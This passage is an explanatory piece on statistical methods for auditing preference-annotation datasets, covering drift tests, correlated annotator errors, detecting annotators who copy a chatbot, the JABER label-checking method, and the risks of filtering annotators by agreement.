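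In the invented dataset, the two repeated anchor items give 80 pairs of answers from weeks one and ten. If people repeat a preference only 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about 26 answers will change even without drift. The result would be statistically significant only if at least 19 of those 26 changed in the same direction. It would apply only to those two items, so a team testing for a general taste for brevity would need more anchor items.

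If the team doesn't know when a change happened, it can compare agreement before and after each of the nine boundaries between weeks and take the largest difference, measured in standard errors. Applying the usual 5% threshold at every boundary raises the overall risk of a false alarm to as much as 37%. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.77 standard errors keeps that risk below 5%.

Dates from the team's records allow a sharper test. If a new guideline took effect in week six, the team can test for a change at that date alone and needs no higher threshold. It can also test dates on which nothing relevant happened. If a method finds changes on those dates too, it is probably reacting to ordinary variation. Zhang and Esposito used the public launches of new models as such dates, because their own agent kept running on fixed versions.

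Agreement scores for each batch are more useful than a cumulative score. In the Setswana project, Abdulmumin and colleagues found a cumulative kappa of 0.76, conventionally "excellent", even though agreement in the last batch had fallen to 0.60. They also checked whether harder material explained the decline. Agreement hardly varied with tweet length or with the confidence score from language-identification software, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule out other kinds of difficulty.

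### Testing for shared error

The team can also use the 30 settled anchor items to check whether annotators make the same mistakes, by calculating the correlation between the errors of every two annotators. One pair's correlation has a standard error of about 0.18, so a single pair is weak evidence, but there are 380 pairs in which both annotators work for the same vendor and 400 in which they work for different vendors.

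Difficult items make errors correlate across all annotators, so the team can look at how much higher the average correlation is within vendors than between them. To test this gap, the team can randomly reassign the forty annotators to two groups of twenty, recalculate the gap, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these groupings produce a gap as large as the real one, people at the same vendor probably share some cause of error. The cause could be their training, their manager or a different version of the guidelines, and the records may show which. The test can't detect a mistake that both vendors share, because such a mistake doesn't widen the gap.

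Thirty items cover few topics, so the team might also collect second labels on 2,000 ordinary comparisons, half from the same vendor and half from the other. It can then measure how the two annotators' residuals correlate. A residual is 1 if the annotator chose A or 0 if they chose B, minus the reward model's probability for A. Errors in the reward model also make residuals correlate. If it gives A a probability of 60% when careful annotators would choose A 80% of the time, both residuals will tend to be positive. If it is off by 20 points in either direction on every comparison, the residuals of two annotators who work independently will have a correlation of 0.2. Subtracting the correlation across vendors from the correlation within vendors again removes this effect. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13.

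Annotators may also make more errors at the same times. To test whether two people's errors coincide more than chance would predict, an audit can compare their actual overlap with the overlap after one record is shifted in time. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a study of how readers divide Sumerian myths into segments, shifts one sequence by a random distance 1,000 times, which preserves its order but breaks its alignment with the other. Ordinary shuffling would make chance overlap look too rare, because it breaks up each person's streaks, and two streaky sequences overlap by chance more often than two shuffled ones. An annotation team could shift one person's record by whole days, which preserves the time of day, so that the test doesn't flag two people just because both tire in the late afternoon.

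A different test looks for annotators who copy a chatbot. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, have the team collect a language model's answers to the same questions. They then take only the questions on which the model gave one particular answer, and calculate

score = agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions.

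Suppose the model chose A on every comparison in a set. Two honest annotators both choose A on 65% of the comparisons, both choose B on 15%, and differ on the other 20%, so they agree 80% of the time. Each chooses A 75% of the time, so their answers to two different comparisons would match 62.5% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.175. Two annotators who copy the model always choose A, so their answers match 100% of the time on the same comparison and across different ones, and their score is zero. Annotators who click randomly also score zero on average.

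The team's model has to resemble the one annotators use. Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions with five kinds of language model on two sets of human labels, and the models' answers usually remained correlated after this adjustment. The method should therefore catch people who copy or click randomly some of the time, but not those who combine a model's answers with their own in more sophisticated ways. The cheating in the experiments was simulated. The test also can't find mistakes that honest annotators share, because those mistakes raise their scores too.

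### Evidence that agreement can't provide

None of these tests can find an error that affects everyone equally, such as the wrong date that all forty annotators chose.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how a result can look stable even when annotators may share a bias. Annotators preferred the higher-quality of two outputs 66.9% of the time, and leaving out any one annotator moved this figure only between 66.1% and 67.5%. But comparing annotators with one another could not have revealed a bias they all shared. The researchers then had annotators return for 300 matched comparisons in which the other output was now the longer one. Under an assumption about how the two sets compare, they estimate that about 66% of the preference above chance, or roughly 11 of the 17 percentage points, was associated with length. This estimate is uncertain because they reversed the lengths by generating a new version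 of the weaker output, which may also have changed its quality.

Rewriting a response in this way tests one suspected bias. Expert checks can find errors that nobody suspected, provided the team includes comparisons where all annotators agreed. If experts check 100 randomly chosen unanimous labels and find no errors, the true error rate among unanimous labels is probably below 3%. Experts can also share habits, such as favoring technical detail, so they should judge by the written instruction without seeing the original labels.

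Some comparisons have answers that an auditor can verify by running a program, checking a calculation, or looking up a date. These comparisons are a biased sample of the dataset, though, because they exclude questions of judgment, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder.

A team can also ask people whose errors are likely to have different causes. If the original annotators worked quickly without a search engine, ten others with search access and more time would probably catch the wrong date. New annotators from the same vendor, with the same training and screen, are much more likely to repeat the mistake.

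### Strain as a possible shared cause

Few teams record whether their annotators work under lasting strain, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose as a shared cause of error. They hypothesize that annotators under such strain may come to reward responses that immediately comfort the user, validate them unconditionally, mirror their feelings, and delay practical advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together, and policy training can amplify a small shift.

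No one has tested the hypothesis on preference annotators. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced violent material, high quotas and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways strain could affect preference data. Annotators might bring strain from other work for the same vendor, in which case their assignment history should predict their choices. Or the preference task might contain distressing prompts, in which case choices should shift within a session as annotators see more of them.

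Since datasets rarely record an annotator's condition, the proposed audit uses proxies:

- the share of sensitive prompts among an annotator's recent items
- the length of sessions and the gaps between labels
- topic groups, from tags or from the similarity of prompts
- sudden changes in the labels around events such as a new guideline, model or vendor policy

A correlation between these proxies and the labels would not establish that strain is the cause. An annotator who has just read ten prompts about grief may label differently because they have learned what a good answer looks like. If labels stayed stable after controlling for topic, model and guideline version, that would weaken the strain hypothesis.

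The five predictions concern both annotators and the models trained on their labels.

| Prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Annotators favour unconditional validation more as their total exposure grows | Private records for each annotator |
| The comforting style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones | Responses from public models |
| Models trained with different annotators under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Responses, plus knowledge of annotation conditions |
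| Affected models validate distressed users more and redirect them less | Responses, plus knowledge of annotation conditions |
| On prompts between emotional support and safety refusal, affected models engage more and give fewer stock refusals | Responses, plus knowledge of annotation conditions |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mark only the first as impossible to test from outside. The last three compare models whose annotators are known to have worked under different conditions, so in practice they also depend on information that companies seldom publish.

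A model may seem emotionally warm for several reasons unrelated to annotator strain. Its developer may have wanted it to be warm, features such as voice may make it seem warmer, users may project feelings onto it, and a system prompt or later training may have changed its tone. The other four predictions could come true for such reasons, so the first is the most informative because it concerns the annotators themselves.

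The proposed pilot study would not settle the question either. It would compare three successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly released language model, using 200 prompts and five responses to each. GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the preference ratings for new comparisons in that model's training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the pilot can show only whether their measures of style are reliable and distinguish between kinds of prompt.

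A company with its own annotators could run a more direct test. Even when prompts are assigned at random, some annotators will judge an evenly matched pair after many sensitive prompts and others after few, so the company could compare the two groups. If heavy exposure to sensitive prompts raises the share choosing the more comforting response from 50% to 65%, about 170 labels in each group would be enough to detect it. If the company ignored exposure, it would have to detect the overall shift of 3 points from the earlier example, which would take over 4,300 labels in each group. Deliberately adding distressing material would raise ethical problems, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that studies which induce stress need ethical review.

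### Choosing the next check

When an audit casts doubt on a label, a second annotator asked to check it may share the first one's bias. Yang and colleagues designed JABER to decide how to handle such labels. It keeps a probability for each combination of whether the current label is right and whether a shared bias is active. It then chooses among five actions: accept the label, have someone inspect it, get a new label that replaces the old one if they differ, send the case to arbitration, or leave it unresolved.

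In its model, the log-odds that an inspector approves the label are

w + d if the label is right, and −w + d if it is wrong.

Here w measures how well inspectors recognise a correct label, and d is the effect of the shared bias, which is zero when the bias is inactive. In a made-up example, w is 1 and an active bias adds 2 in favour of the current label. An inspector then approves a wrong label 73% of the time when the bias is active, the same rate as for a right label when it is inactive. Suppose the label has a 60% chance of being right and the bias has a 50% chance of being active. After two approvals, ignoring the bias gives a 92% chance that the label is right, while the joint calculation gives 78%.

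A new label can correct an error that another inspection would miss, if the bias affects the new label differently. In a test on factual claims, Yang and colleagues gave the inspecting and relabelling models the same false background note, which dated the publication of *The Hobbit* one day late. Both models supported the wrong label, and JABER's estimated probability that this label was right rose to 76%. JABER still chose arbitration, in which another model searched for evidence without seeing the note and restored the right label.

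JABER plans several steps ahead to minimise the expected loss, a weighted total of checks, wrong labels and unresolved labels. In simulations, this loss was 4.65% lower on average than for a version that tracked correctness and bias separately, and 10.05% lower than for one that looked only one step ahead. Both comparisons gave a wrong label 80 times the weight of an inspection and an unresolved label 20 times. With weights of 20 and 10, the gain over the one-step version fell to 3.40%. The simulated judgements came from the same formula that JABER uses, with known parameters, so these gains show what the method can achieve when its assumptions hold. When the researchers generated the judgements from somewhat different formulas, the gain over separate tracking was still between 2% and 6%.

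A method can have a lower loss and still make more mistakes. With the smaller penalties, JABER accepted wrong labels more often than the version with separate probabilities in five of six settings. Its loss was still lower because making fewer checks reduced the loss by more than the extra errors increased it.

The test on factual claims used language models throughout and had only 40 claims. JABER and four of the seven methods compared with it made no errors. JABER cost 2.67% less than the version with separate probabilities and the same as a plan that fixed the order of checks in advance. When the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels were lower, JABER's loss was 19% higher than that of the version with separate probabilities.

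Two of the paper's smaller findings may be more useful to an annotation team than the full method. On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, follow-up judgements supported wrong labels 68.5% of the time and right ones 68.8%, so paying for them would have wasted money. On another dataset, follow-up judgements helped detect errors, but the replacement labels were wrong more often than the originals. A team can measure both rates on its anchor items before buying thousands of follow-up judgements.

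### Collecting data that can be audited

The tests above depend on choices that have to be made before collection, when they take little effort. Randomly assigning comparisons to annotators, and randomising their order and the side on which each response appears, keeps differences in material from looking like differences in annotators. Assignment can't be fully random when the work requires expertise. A team shouldn't send questions about doses to people chosen at random from the whole pool, but it can randomise among those with medical training.

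Some of the same annotators also need to work across weeks, because a change of annotators can hide or create a trend. Zhang and Esposito compare the problem to separating the effects of workers and firms on wages, which is possible only because some workers change firms. Keeping some annotators from both vendors throughout provides this overlap, and their labels on the repeated items can show whether their standards change.

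In the invented dataset, 2,000 of the 20,000 labels are on anchor items. Adding second labels for 2,000 ordinary comparisons would raise the total to 22,000. About 18% of the labels would then be for measurement, although the second labels would also help train the reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that such checks cost too much by pointing out that even a small set of repeated items is informative, but they don't say how small it can be.

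How often to check depends on how fast annotators change. By a formula that Zhang and Esposito derive for monitoring an AI agent, the best interval between checks is

√( 2 × cost of a check / (cost of uncertainty × drift per week) ),

where drift is the variance that each week adds. The formula applies when sampling noise is small compared with the drift between checks. If annotators' habits drift four times as fast by this measure, the team should check them twice as often.

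Repeated items also don't reveal consistent differences in interpretation. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test. To find such differences, a team can look for kinds of comparison on which two groups disagree although they agree on most others, or ask annotators to explain their choices.

### The risk of filtering

After an audit, researchers may want to remove the annotators who look worst. Fleisig and colleagues tested three common ways of ranking annotators on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the careless ones. In the first, 123 people rated potentially harmful language and 15% were careless, and in the second, 207 crowd workers answered questions about their jobs and 19% were careless.

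The methods worked best when they removed only the lowest-ranked 2–4% of people. On the survey of crowd workers, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Beyond about 5% (two people in a team of forty), filtering moved the average answers further from those of the careful annotators, because it removed people who merely disagreed. Most careless annotators were indistinguishable from careful ones, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly.

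Filtering annotators by agreement can remove a minority preference. Suppose thirty of the forty annotators choose the longer of two sound responses 70% of the time and the other ten choose it 30% of the time. All of them are careful, and the instruction allows either choice. An annotator from the larger group agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 54% of the time, and one from the smaller group 46%. If the team removes the ten people with the lowest agreement, the share of labels for the longer response rises from 60% to 70%. Average agreement also rises, which makes the filtered data look better.

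More elaborate models can make the same mistake. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that traditional models of annotator skill can underrate good annotators when a subgroup consistently disagrees with the rest. Its method estimates separate correct answers for each subgroup. In simulations, it recovered the minority's answers even though the minority supplied a quarter as much data as the majority. But some items may have too few minority annotators for the method to distinguish real disagreement from carelessness.

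Filtering by inconsistency is no safer. In PluriHarms, it changed the harm verdicts, with no evidence that the new verdicts were better. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a team couldn't have avoided it by recruiting people with different traits.

A team can often remove labels instead of people. Welz and Alfons recommend keeping the answers someone gave before they stopped paying attention and treating the later ones as missing. For the tired annotator with one bad hour, that would mean losing 25 labels and keeping 475. Before dropping anyone, the team can check whether that person fails on settled anchor items or only disagrees with colleagues where the instruction allows either choice.
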